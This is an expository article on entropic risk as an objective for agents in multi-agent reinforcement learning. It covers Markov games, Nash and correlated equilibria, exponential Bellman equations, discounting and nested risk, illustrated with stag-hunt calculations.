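# Entropic risk as the objective of agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

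## Markov games, equilibria and the entropic risk measure

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. Each agent collects numerical rewards that depend partly on what the others do. Researchers usually assume that an agent maximises its expected return, which is its total reward averaged over all possible outcomes. Such an agent is indifferent between a sure 2 and a coin flip for 4 or nothing, whereas many real decision-makers would prefer one to the other. Fei and Xu (2024), in *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of investors, some of whom speculate while others are required by regulation to avoid risk.

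Entropic risk is an alternative objective that sets each agent's attitude to risk with one number, the risk coefficient β. An agent is risk-seeking if β is above 0 and risk-averse if β is below 0. As β approaches 0, the objective approaches expected return.

### Markov games

The standard model of a shared environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit the model to Lloyd Shapley and its adoption in reinforcement learning to Michael Littman. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, transition probabilities, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. At every step, all agents observe the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action determine each agent's reward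 and the probabilities of the next state. The game is called "Markov" because nothing earlier in the episode affects those probabilities. In many papers, play continues forever instead of ending after H steps, and a discount factor shrinks later rewards so that the total stays finite. A game is general-sum when the agents' rewards need not be opposed, as in chess, or identical, as in a team.

An agent's policy gives the probability of each of its actions for each state and step. The agent's return R is the sum of the rewards it collects over the episode. R can be random even when all policies are fixed, because the agents' actions and the state transitions may be random. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the single-agent version of the model, in which the other agents are part of the environment. This no longer holds when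 the other agents are also learning, as Garrido-Merchán explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026).

The stag hunt is the standard example of a general-sum game with a coordination problem. Two hunters each choose, without conferring, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them. Suppose each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 0 for hunting the stag alone, and 2 for hunting a hare, whatever the other does. Played once, this is a Markov game with one state and a horizon of 1.

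*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) has a longer version of the stag hunt on a grid. Hares are close to where the two agents start, and stags are in the corners. An agent picks up a resource by walking over it. The agents receive payoffs when they are next to each other, both are carrying a resource, and at least one chooses to interact. An agent that brings a stag to a partner with a hare earns 0, while the partner earns 2. Both then restart empty-handed, so one episode can include several hunts. The state includes the agents' positions and what they carry. An agent that walks to a corner for a stag is already taking the risk that its partner will bring a hare.

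### Three kinds of equilibrium

A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's value given the other agents' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently and each plays a best response, so no agent gains by deviating alone. For agents who maximise expected return, the one-shot stag hunt has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each chooses between stag and hare with equal probability. In the third, hunting stag returns 4 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 2, which is the same as the return from hunting hare.

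In a correlated equilibrium, the agents' actions need not be independent. A mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by adopting a rule of the form "when told to do a, do b instead". *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* (Ni, Song et al., 2022) calls such a rule a strategy modification. In the stag hunt, the mediator could toss one coin and send both hunters after the stag on heads and after hares on tails. Neither hunter would gain by disobeying, and no pair of independent policies produces this joint distribution.

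The conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are weaker still. Each agent must do at least as well by always following the mediator as by committing, before it hears any recommendation, to a policy of its own. An agent may still want to reject some recommendations once it hears them. With only two actions per agent, as in the one-shot stag hunt, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide, because switching to "always hare" changes the agent's action only when the recommendation was stag.

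Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, because when players act independently, a recommendation gives a player no information about what the others will do. Every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because the strategy modifications that must not benefit a player include ignoring the mediator and always playing a fixed action. Ni and colleagues state this order, but Fei and Xu reverse it, making coarse correlated equilibria the smallest class. This looks like a writing error, since they go on to infer that correlated and coarse correlated equilibria exist from the existence of Nash equilibria, which requires the order given here.

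Learning algorithms typically only approximate an equilibrium. Papers such as *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) therefore define an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. Whether an agent gains by deviating depends on β, which affects how the agent values a random return.

### Entropic risk

For an agent with risk coefficient β, the entropic risk of a random return R is

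(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where log is the natural logarithm, and the value at β = 0 is E[R]. Despite the name, more of it is better: the agent maximises it. The exponential converts each possible return into a utility, E averages the utilities, and the logarithm with its factor 1/β converts the average back into units of reward. The result is the sure payoff that the agent would accept in exchange for the gamble, which economists call the certainty equivalent.

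If a hunter goes after the stag while the partner decides by coin toss, the return is 4 or 0 with equal probability, so the risk-neutral value is 2. At β = 1, the average of exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and exp(0) = 1 is 27.8, and the entropic value is its logarithm, 3.325. At β = −1, the average of exp(−4) and 1 is 0.509, and the entropic value is minus its logarithm, 0.675. A hare is worth a certain 2, so the hunter prefers the stag for any positive β and the hare for any negative β.

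Coin-tossing is therefore no longer an equilibrium when β is nonzero. The other two Nash equilibria remain equilibria at every β because the partner's action is certain. Nothing in the one-shot game is then random, and the value of a certain payoff does not depend on β.

For small β, entropic risk is approximately the mean plus a bonus or a charge for variance:

E[R] + (β/2) Var[R] + higher terms in β.

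Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use this expansion to explain how β weighs the spread of the return against its average. For a normally distributed return the first two terms are exact, as Marthe, Bounan and colleagues note in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025). Otherwise the approximation is good only when |β| multiplied by the spread of returns is small, so a wider spread calls for a β closer to 0. The lottery has mean 2 and variance 4, which gives these values:

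| β | Entropic risk of "4 or 0" | Mean + (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.069 | −18 |
| −1 | 0.675 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.801 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.199 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.325 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.931 | 22 |

The approximation is very accurate at β = ±0.1. It equals the best possible payoff at β = 1 and the worst at β = −1, and for larger |β| it falls outside the range of possible payoffs. The exact entropic risk always stays within that range. It rises with β, approaching the best possible payoff as β goes to plus infinity and the worst as β goes to minus infinity. In those limits the probabilities of the outcomes no longer matter, so an infinitely risk-seeking agent values a one-in-a-million chance of 4 at 4.

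Föllmer and Knispel point out in their survey *Convex Risk Measures* that entropic risk is additive over independent gambles, which matters for games with many steps. An agent with β = −1 values a hundred independent plays of the lottery at a hundred times 0.675, or about 67.5. The average total is 200, and the chance of a total of 67.5 or less is roughly one in a trillion. So an agent with a fixed negative β does not become less cautious over a long run of independent gambles.

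### The dual form

Entropic risk can also take the form of an ordinary average under the wrong probabilities. Write P for the true distribution of outcomes and Q for any other. The KL divergence KL(Q‖P), the sum of Q log(Q/P) over outcomes, is zero when Q equals P and grows as they separate. Noorani and colleagues state the equivalence for both signs of β:

- for β > 0, entropic risk is the maximum over Q of E_Q[R] − (1/β) KL(Q‖P);
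- for β < 0, it is the minimum over Q of E_Q[R] + (1/|β|) KL(Q‖P).

A risk-seeking agent evaluates the gamble under favourably distorted odds and subtracts a penalty for the distortion. A risk-averse agent evaluates it under unfavourably distorted odds and adds the penalty, which limits how pessimistic those odds can be. In both cases, the optimal distribution is found by multiplying each outcome's true probability by exp(βR) and rescaling so that the total is 1. A larger |β| reduces the penalty for a given distortion.

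In the lottery, setting β = 1 raises the chance of winning 4 from 50 to 98.2 per cent, which raises the average to 3.928. Subtracting the penalty of 0.603 gives 3.325, as before. Setting β = −1 lowers the chance of winning to 1.8 per cent and the average to 0.072. Adding the penalty of 0.603 gives 0.675.

In a game, the odds may be those of another agent's action. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets up the dual form this way, with P as a distribution over actions. The hunter with β = 1 values the stag as if the coin-tossing partner were almost sure to come along, minus the penalty. This describes only how the hunter values the stag, and the hunter may still know that the coin is fair.

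### Shifting and scaling the rewards

Adding a constant c to the return raises every policy's entropic value by c, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The exponential exp(β(R + c)) equals exp(βc) times exp(βR), and taking the logarithm and dividing by β turns the factor exp(βc) into an added c. If c is added to the reward at every step instead, the ranking is unchanged as long as all episodes have the same length. Otherwise the constant favours longer or shorter episodes, as it would for a risk-neutral agent. Föllmer and Knispel cite a theorem of Bruno de Finetti showing that, in the risk-averse case they treat, entropic risk and the plain expectation are the only certainty equivalents that rise by c when c is added to the return.

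Doubling all of an agent's rewards has the same effect on its behaviour as doubling β, because the entropic risk of 2R at coefficient β is twice the entropic risk of R at coefficient 2β, and the factor of two does not change how the agent ranks its options. For the agent with β = −1, raising the prize from 4 to 8 increases the value of the coin flip only from 0.675 to 0.693, and no prize could raise it above log 2, which is also about 0.693. At β = 1, the same change more than doubles the value, from 3.325 to 7.307.

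A value of β therefore means little without the units of reward. Fei and Xu assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the stag hunt's payoffs by 4 would fit them into that range, and a hunter with β = 1 on the original scale would then need β = 4 to play the same way.

### Origins, and the trouble with signs

The formula comes from exponential utility in economics. Howard and Matheson (1972) made it an objective for sequential decisions in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, where they called it the "certain equivalent reward". Financial mathematicians later adopted its risk-averse case as an example of a convex risk measure, a rule for setting capital requirements that does not penalise diversification.

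Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common alternative, is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent, and does not depend on how good the others are. Unlike entropic risk, it scales in proportion to the rewards, but Marthe and colleagues note that a policy that maximises CVaR over many steps usually has to depend on the reward accumulated so far.

Papers disagree about the sign of the coefficient. In *RASR* (2022) and in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) a positive coefficient means risk aversion, and the second of these even calls it β. Work that minimises a cost C in place of maximising a reward brings in another change of sign. The conversions are mechanical:

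| Objective | A positive coefficient means | β in the convention above | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] | risk-seeking | β | Fei and Xu |
| Maximise −(1/α) log E[exp(−αR)] | risk-averse | −α | *RASR* |
| Minimise (1/γ) log E[exp(−γR)], a capital requirement | risk-averse | −γ | Föllmer and Knispel |
| Minimise (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)], with C = −R | risk-averse | −θ | problems with costs |

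Some authors drop the logarithm, which is harmless if they account for the sign of β. Maximising entropic risk is equivalent to maximising E[exp(βR)] when β is positive and minimising it when β is negative. Ghaemi and colleagues write the discounted objective as the maximisation of E[exp(βR)] for either sign, but with a negative β, this objective as written would favour low returns.

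## Value and action-value functions under entropic risk

The value function V measures how good it is for an agent to be in a state, and the action-value function Q measures how good it is to take a particular action in that state, assuming in both cases that the agents follow given policies afterwards. For a risk-neutral agent, V and Q are expected values of the sum of the remaining rewards. An agent with a nonzero β uses the entropic risk of that sum instead.

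### A pair of functions for each agent

Fei and Xu give every agent m its own coefficient β_m. Let R_h be the sum of the rewards that agent m collects from step h to the last step, H. If all agents follow a joint policy π, agent m's functions are

- V_h(s) = (1/β_m) log E[exp(β_m R_h)], given that the state at step h is s;
- Q_h(s, a) = (1/β_m) log E[exp(β_m R_h)], given that the state at step h is s and the agents take the joint action a.

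In a two-player game, Q therefore has an entry for every combination of the agent's action and its partner's. (Fei and Xu introduce the reward as a function of the agent's own action alone, but their later formulas use the joint action, which is the standard definition.)

Both functions are in units of reward. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, V_h lies between 0 and the number of steps left, whatever the coefficient. The other agents' coefficients affect agent m's values only through the policies those agents choose.

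Risk attitudes also change games that look strictly competitive. Suppose player B pays player A 4 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If both players have β = −1, A values the bet at 0.675 and B values it at −3.325. Their rewards always sum to zero, but their values sum to −2.65. Both would be better off if B paid A 2 to call off the bet. For their values to be exactly opposed, their coefficients must also be opposite, because the entropic risk of −R at −β is minus the entropic risk of R at β.

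In *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) study a game in which players take turns, one trying to raise the entropic risk of a total reward R and the other trying to lower it, so their values are exactly opposed. The first player is risk-averse, so the second is risk-seeking when treated as an agent whose reward is −R.

### The exponential Bellman equation

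A Bellman equation expresses a state's value in terms of the values of its possible next states, so an agent can compute values backwards from the end of the episode. Below, β is agent m's coefficient, r_h(s, a) is its reward at step h, and P_h(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′.

1. Multiply the definition of Q by β and take exponentials: exp(βQ_h(s, a)) = E[exp(βR_h)], given s and a.
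2. The return is a sum, R_h = r_h(s, a) + R_{h+1}, and the exponential of a sum is a product. The right-hand side becomes E[exp(βr_h(s, a)) × exp(βR_{h+1})].
3. Given s and a, the reward is a known number, so its factor comes out of the expectation: exp(βr_h(s, a)) × E[exp(βR_{h+1})].
4. Split the remaining expectation by the next state. It becomes the sum over s′ of P_h(s′ | s, a) × E[exp(βR_{h+1}) given s′]. The game is Markov, so once s′ is known, s and a carry no further information about R_{h+1}.
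5. By the definition of V, the expectation given s′ is exp(βV_{h+1}(s′)).

The result is

exp(βQ_h(s, a)) = exp(βr_h(s, a)) × Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) exp(βV_{h+1}(s′)).

Splitting the definition of V by joint action in the same way gives

exp(βV_h(s)) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) exp(βQ_h(s, a)).

The recursion starts from V_{H+1} = 0, since no reward follows the last step. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the equation its name, though earlier authors had used it. Taking logarithms and dividing by β returns it to units of reward:

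Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) exp(βV_{h+1}(s′)),

V_h(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a π_h(a | s) exp(βQ_h(s, a)).

Line 2 uses the additivity of rewards, which helps there because the utility is exponential. Past reward multiplies the exponential of every option by the same factor, so the agent can rank its options without knowing how much reward it has already collected. An agent that maximized the expected square root of its return would need to know that amount, because the square root of r + R′ does not split into a part for r and a part for R′. The survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) handles such utilities by adding the accumulated reward to the state, which is unnecessary when the utility is exponential.

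An agent that maximises entropic risk therefore plays the rest of an episode from a given state and step in the same way, whether its earlier rewards were high or low. Baier and colleagues contrast this with conditional value at risk, under which an optimal strategy can become reckless after a run of bad luck.

To recover the ordinary Bellman equations, subtract 1 from both sides of each exponential equation and divide by β. As β goes to 0, (exp(βx) − 1)/β goes to x for any number x. The equations become

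Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) and V_h(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) Q_h(s, a),

which are the ordinary ones.

The exponential form also helps an agent that must learn the transition probabilities from experience. Since exp(βQ) is a plain average, the agent can estimate it by averaging exp(β(r + V)) over past visits to the same state and action. Fei and colleagues used the equation to improve a bound on the regret of a single learner, which is the total value it loses by not playing the best policy from the start. In the earlier analysis, an error in V could grow by a factor of exp(|β|H) at each step backwards, or exp(|β|H²) over the H steps of an episode. With positive β and rewards between 0 and 1, an error in exp(βV) grows by at most exp(β) per step. For β = 1 and ten steps, the compounded factor is about 10^43 in the earlier analysis and 22,000 in the new one. Fei and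 Xu later based their regret bounds for several agents on the same equation.

### A worked example

An agent can take an action, "go", that gives an immediate reward of 1. The game then moves to a good state with probability 0.8 or a bad state with probability 0.2. In the good state, the agent receives a reward of 3 or 1, depending on which of two equally likely actions its partner takes. In the bad state, the agent receives 0. In both cases, the episode then ends.

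With β = 1, the calculation works backward from the end. In the good state, the average of exp(3) ≈ 20.09 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72 is 11.40, so the state's value is log(11.40) ≈ 2.434. The bad state has value 0, and exp(0) = 1. One step earlier, the average of the exponentiated values of the next states is 0.8 × 11.40 + 0.2 × 1 = 9.32. Its logarithm is 2.232, and adding the immediate reward of 1 gives Q = 3.232.

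| | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the good state | 1.566 | 2 | 2.434 |
| Value of the bad state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q of "go" | 2.002 | 2.6 | 3.232 |

The definition gives the same answer without recursion. The total return is 4 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.2. At β = 1, the average of exp(R) over these outcomes is 25.34, and its logarithm is again 3.232. The outcome of 4 accounts for 86 per cent of that average, although its probability is only 0.4. A learner with a large positive β therefore depends heavily on having sampled the best outcomes often enough.

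The agent has to average the exponentials over its partner's actions before it takes a logarithm. Replacing the partner's random choice with its average effect, a reward of 2, would change nothing for a risk-neutral agent, but it would raise the Q of "go" from 2.002 to 2.177 at β = −1 and lower it from 3.232 to 2.810 at β = 1. Some authors deliberately use different objectives that cover only some of the randomness.

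### Best responses

When agent m computes a best response, the other agents' policies are fixed. The agent controls only its own action, b, and the others' joint action, c, is random from its point of view. The value of b is therefore

q_h(s, b) = (1/β) log Σ_c π_h(c | s) exp(βQ_h(s, b, c)),

where Q assumes that agent m goes on to play its best response at later steps. The agent picks the b with the largest q, sets V_h(s) equal to that maximum, and moves one step back. A single backward pass through the episode gives the whole policy.

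If β is positive, the action with the largest average of exp(βQ) has the largest q, because the logarithm is increasing. If β is negative, the factor 1/β reverses the order, so the action with the smallest average has the largest q. The same rule applies when comparing whole policies by E[exp(βR)]. Marthe and colleagues cover both cases by maximising sign(β) × E[exp(βR)].

Suppose the agent in the example has a second action, "stay", with a guaranteed return of 2.3. At β = 0 and β = 1, going is worth 2.6 and 3.232, so the agent goes. At β = −1, the average exponential is 0.135 for going and 0.100 for staying. Because β is negative, the smaller average gives the higher value, so the agent stays. The preference switches at β ≈ −0.44, where going is also worth 2.3.

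The agent never needs to randomise to respond optimally. If it mixes its own actions, exp(βV) is a weighted average of the exponentials exp(βq), so V falls between the lowest and the highest q. The agent with β = −1 gets 2.140 if it tosses a coin between going and staying, and 2.3 if it just stays. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), a paper on cooperative agents with limited information, gives the same recursion for a single decision-maker who sees the state, and notes that a deterministic policy is optimal.

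When two actions have equal q, every mixture of them has that value too, even if mixing increases the variance of the return. So a risk-averse agent with an entropic objective is willing to randomise between them, as a mixed Nash equilibrium requires. An agent that maximises the mean return minus a variance penalty might not be willing to, because mixing two actions with different means adds variance.

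In a Nash equilibrium of the Markov game, every agent plays a best response to the others. Each state and step can therefore be treated as a one-shot game in which agent m's payoff from the joint action a is exp(β_m Q_h(s, a)), with a minus sign in front if β_m is negative. Players maximise expected payoff in this one-shot game, so Fei and Xu can pass the signed exponentials to standard equilibrium solvers without adapting the solvers to risk. The reduction also shows that a game with finitely many states, actions and steps always has a Nash equilibrium, whatever the agents' risk coefficients, because one can apply John Nash's existence theorem to each one-shot game, working backwards from the last step.

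### Discounting

In games without a last step, authors usually multiply the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Entropic risk and discounting do not combine neatly. The return is now R = r + γR′, where R′ is the discounted return from the next step on. Line 2 of the derivation still works and gives exp(βr) × exp(βγR′). But the coefficient on R′ is now γβ instead of β, so the next state's value at the original coefficient is no help. The value function needs the coefficient as a second argument:

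Q(s, a; β) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) exp(γβ V(s′; γβ)).

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) analyse this recursion in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*. The agent acts with coefficient γβ after one step, γ²β after two, and so on, approaching risk neutrality. This happens because discounting shrinks later rewards, which has the same effect as shrinking β.

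The best action in a state therefore depends on when the agent reaches it. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example that they credit to a 1976 paper by Jaquette. With γ = 1/2 and β = −1, a decision-maker chooses between two gambles at every second step, forever. The bold gamble pays 8 or nothing with equal probability one step after the choice, which is the familiar lottery of 4 or nothing when discounted to the moment of choice. The cautious gamble pays 1 immediately and has a 10 per cent chance of paying 8 one step later.

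At the first choice, the bold gamble is worth 0.675 and the cautious one 1.103. By the second choice, two steps later, the coefficient has shrunk to −1/4, and the bold gamble is worth 1.520 and the cautious one 1.261, both valued from that step. The best policy is therefore to choose the cautious gamble once and the bold one every time after that. The preference switches when the coefficient is about −0.456, so an agent that started at β = −4 would choose the cautious gamble twice, and one that started at −16 would choose it three times.

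An agent that solved the problem afresh at the second choice, again with β = −1, would choose the cautious gamble. The problem is therefore not time-consistent in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's sense, which requires the original plan to remain optimal when the problem is solved again later. The agent can keep to its plan by remembering its current coefficient or, equivalently, by treating time as part of the state.

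Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner prove that, with finitely many states and actions, for every γ there is an interval of risk coefficients around 0 where one stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step, is optimal. A coefficient outside the interval shrinks over time until it enters, so some optimal policy becomes stationary after finitely many steps. They also found a false inequality in an earlier proof of the first result and replaced the argument. With infinitely many states, the optimal policy may never become stationary. These theorems are about a single decision-maker, so in a game they apply to an agent's best response to opponents with stationary policies. They do not show that equilibrium policies also become stationary.

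### Nested entropic risk

Many authors want stationary policies from the first step, and get them by changing the objective. Nested entropic risk, also called recursive entropic risk, uses the original β at every step and discounts the result afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ/β) log Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) exp(βV(s′)).

This equation does not depend on time, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that a stationary policy is optimal in the risk-averse case. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) extends the proof to the risk-seeking case and gives the equations for Q. More recent work on how much data a single learner needs under the nested objective includes *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*.

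The change is more than a technical convenience. In Jaquette's example, expected return, the entropic risk of the whole discounted return and nested entropic risk each favour a different plan (the last two columns use β = −1):

| Plan | Expected return | Entropic risk of the whole return | Nested entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bold | **2.67** | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| Cautious once, then bold | 2.07 | **1.64** | 1.17 |
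| Always cautious | 1.87 | 1.53 | **1.40** |

The nested objective penalises the bold gamble more than the entropic risk of the whole return does, because it evaluates the prize before discounting it. At β = −1, a coin flip for 8 or nothing is worth 0.693, and discounting by half reduces this to 0.346. With the entropic risk of the whole return, the prize is first discounted to 4, and the gamble is worth 0.675.

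The nested objective evaluates the next state's value with coefficient β, whereas the other objective uses γβ. Since entropic risk increases with its coefficient, nesting makes a risk-averse agent more risk-averse and a risk-seeking agent more risk-seeking. The difference grows for later rewards, because the nested coefficient stays at β while the other keeps shrinking. Two papers that report the same β and γ may therefore describe agents that behave quite differently.

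Nested entropic risk also depends on when the agent learns the outcome of a gamble. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives a reward of 8 or nothing two steps from now, with γ = 1/2 and β = −1. The nested value is 0.337 if the agent learns the outcome after one step, and 0.173 if it learns the outcome only when the reward is due. The entropic risk of the whole return is 0.566 in both cases, because the distribution of the return is the same. A risk-averse agent with the nested objective would therefore give up some reward to learn the outcome earlier, even if it could not act on the information.

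Without discounting, applying entropic risk anew at every step gives the same objective as applying it once to the whole return. Adding a known reward r to a random return changes its entropic risk by exactly r, so the step-by-step recursion is the Bellman equation of the whole return. Fei and Xu's games end after H steps and have no discount factor, so they don't require a choice between the two objectives.

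Baier and colleagues show that discounting can sometimes be left out even when play has no fixed end. Their rewards are never negative, so the total is either finite or infinite. In one example, a risky action gives a total of 2 or infinity with equal probability, and a safe action gives 6. The risky action's expected total is infinite, but its entropic risk at β ≈ −0.69 is 3, so a risk-averse agent with this β chooses the safe action. They also prove that both players in their turn-based games have optimal strategies that use neither memory nor randomness.

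In a game without a last step, however, the exponential Bellman equation does not determine the values. It only multiplies and averages exponentials, so any constant multiple of a solution is also a solution. In a game with H steps, setting V_{H+1} = 0 removes the ambiguity. For games without a last step, Baier and colleagues fix the exponential at 1 in states where the maximising player can get no further reward against a perfect opponent, and at 0 in states where it can guarantee an infinite total reward. The exponentials of the true values are the smallest solution that meets these conditions.

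### Time-consistent risk-aware Markov games

Huang, Pham and Haskell (2019), in *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences*, apply the nested approach to games with several players. Their players minimise costs. Each player i has a one-step risk measure ρ_i, which turns a random cost into a single number, and evaluates the future as

ρ_i(c_0 + γρ_i(c_1 + γρ_i(c_2 + …))),

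where c_t is the player's cost at step t. At every step, ρ_i covers both the random transition and the players' randomised actions. The nesting makes preferences time-consistent. In the equilibrium that Huang and colleagues define, no player can lower its risk from any state by switching to another stationary strategy. They prove that such equilibria exist, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that mutual best responses are possible.

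Their theorem does not cover entropic risk. They assume that every ρ_i is positively homogeneous, so doubling all costs doubles the risk. Conditional value at risk, their main example, has this property, but entropic risk does not. Their assumptions about the dual form also rule out entropic risk, because they require the penalty for distorted probabilities to have a bounded slope. Entropic risk's penalty is the KL divergence, whose slope becomes infinite as the distorted probability of a possible outcome goes to 0.

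Their formula puts the discount factor inside the risk measure, whereas nested entropic risk puts it outside. The position does not affect how a player evaluates the next state if the measure is positively homogeneous, but it does under entropic risk, so users of entropic risk have to choose. Moving the discount factor inside changes the coefficient on the next state's value from β to γβ, which makes the agent less risk-sensitive. Unlike in the recursion for the whole return, the coefficient stays at γβ at every later step, so stationary policies remain optimal.

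Huang and colleagues also give a version of Q-learning that estimates each player's action values from simulated play without a model of the game. They prove that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium with probability 1 under their assumptions, and test it on a game in which two players control a queue.

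## Which sources of randomness the agent is sensitive to

An agent's return can vary because of chance in the environment, the other agents' choices, and, if the agent's policy is random, its own choice of actions. A risk-neutral agent can ignore the distinction, since averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once. When β is nonzero, the value depends on which of the three sources are included inside the exponential. Researchers use the term "entropic risk" for objectives that differ in which sources they include.

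### Three objectives

In a one-shot game, an agent plays action b with probability x(b), the others play the joint action c with probability y(c), and the agent's reward is r(b, c).

Fei and Xu cover all the randomness, including the agent's own:

(1/β) log Σ_b x(b) Σ_c y(c) exp(βr(b, c)).

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, leave out the agent's own mixing. Their agents are risk-averse and minimise a cost with a positive coefficient τ, so β = −τ. They offer two versions. In the aggregate version, the agent first averages its reward over its own mix, separately for each thing the others might do, and then applies entropic risk to what is still random:

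(1/β) log Σ_c y(c) exp(β Σ_b x(b) r(b, c)).

In the action-dependent version, the agent computes the entropic risk of each of its actions and then takes a plain average over its mix:

Σ_b x(b) (1/β) log Σ_c y(c) exp(βr(b, c)).

In Markov games, their agents are averse to the randomness of the transitions as well.

In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, entropic risk covers the joint action, including the agent's own part of it, but not the transitions. The agents there are all risk-seeking and share one reward. A one-shot game has no transitions, so the formula is the same as Fei and Xu's. Over several steps it becomes

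V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the equation for Q is the ordinary risk-neutral one.

Suppose both players in the stag hunt toss a coin between stag and hare. The value to either of them is:

| Randomness covered | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' actions | 1.132 | 2 | 2.868 |
| Partner's action, action-dependent version | 1.337 | 2 | 2.663 |
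| Partner's action, aggregate version | 1.566 | 2 | 2.434 |

The aggregate values are closest to 2 because the hunter's own coin works as a hedge. Averaged over that coin, the hunter gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 1 otherwise, a narrower gamble than 4 or 0. Mazumdar and colleagues describe the aggregate version as the more conservative of the two. That description fits the hedged policies this version encourages but not its values, because for a given mix and a negative β, the aggregate value is never below the action-dependent one.

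Leaving transitions out of the risk measure changes the values of actions in games with several steps. In the worked example of the previous section, the action "go" gave a reward of 1 and led with probability 0.8 to a state where the partner's choice gave 3 or 1. At β = 1, "go" is worth 3.232 to an agent that is sensitive to both the partner and the transition, and 2.947 to one that takes a plain average over the transition. At β = −1, the values are 2.002 and 2.253, respectively. Under the joint-action objective, the value of a gamble also depends on the source of its randomness. At β = 1, an even chance of 4 or nothing is worth 3.325 if the partner's action decides the outcome and 2 if a transition does.

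### When an equilibrium exists

A Nash equilibrium exists under Fei and Xu's objective for any combination of coefficients, because the game reduces to one-shot games with exponential payoffs. The same reduction works for the joint-action objective in games with a last step, because only the calculation of Q changes.

The action-dependent version is linear in the agent's own mixed strategy, so a best response puts weight only on the actions with the highest entropic risk, as it does under Fei and Xu's objective. For the same β, positive or negative, the two objectives therefore have the same Nash equilibria in one-shot games, even though they assign different values to mixed strategies that include worse actions. The difference matters when agents sometimes choose worse actions, as in the risk-averse quantal response equilibria that Mazumdar and colleagues study.

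The aggregate version is concave or convex in the agent's own mixed strategy, depending on the sign of β. In the dual form, a risk-averse agent's value is a minimum over distorted probabilities for the partner's action. For any fixed probabilities, the expression is linear in the agent's strategy, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. Moving partway towards a better strategy therefore secures at least a proportional part of the gain. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in this case. They assume that the penalty is continuous in both distributions. The KL divergence is not continuous when one of the partner's probabilities goes to 0, but the entropic formula is, so their conclusion still holds.

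Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, give a short proof that concavity is enough:

1. Starting from any set of mixes, let each player move to the mix that maximises its value minus the squared distance moved. Concavity makes this mix unique, and it changes continuously with the starting point.
2. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of mixes stays where it is under this rule.
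3. Suppose that a player could still gain an amount g there by switching to another mix. Going a fraction t of the way would gain at least tg, while the distance penalty would be proportional to t². For small t the gain is larger, so the player would have moved. Hence nobody can gain, and the mixes are an equilibrium.

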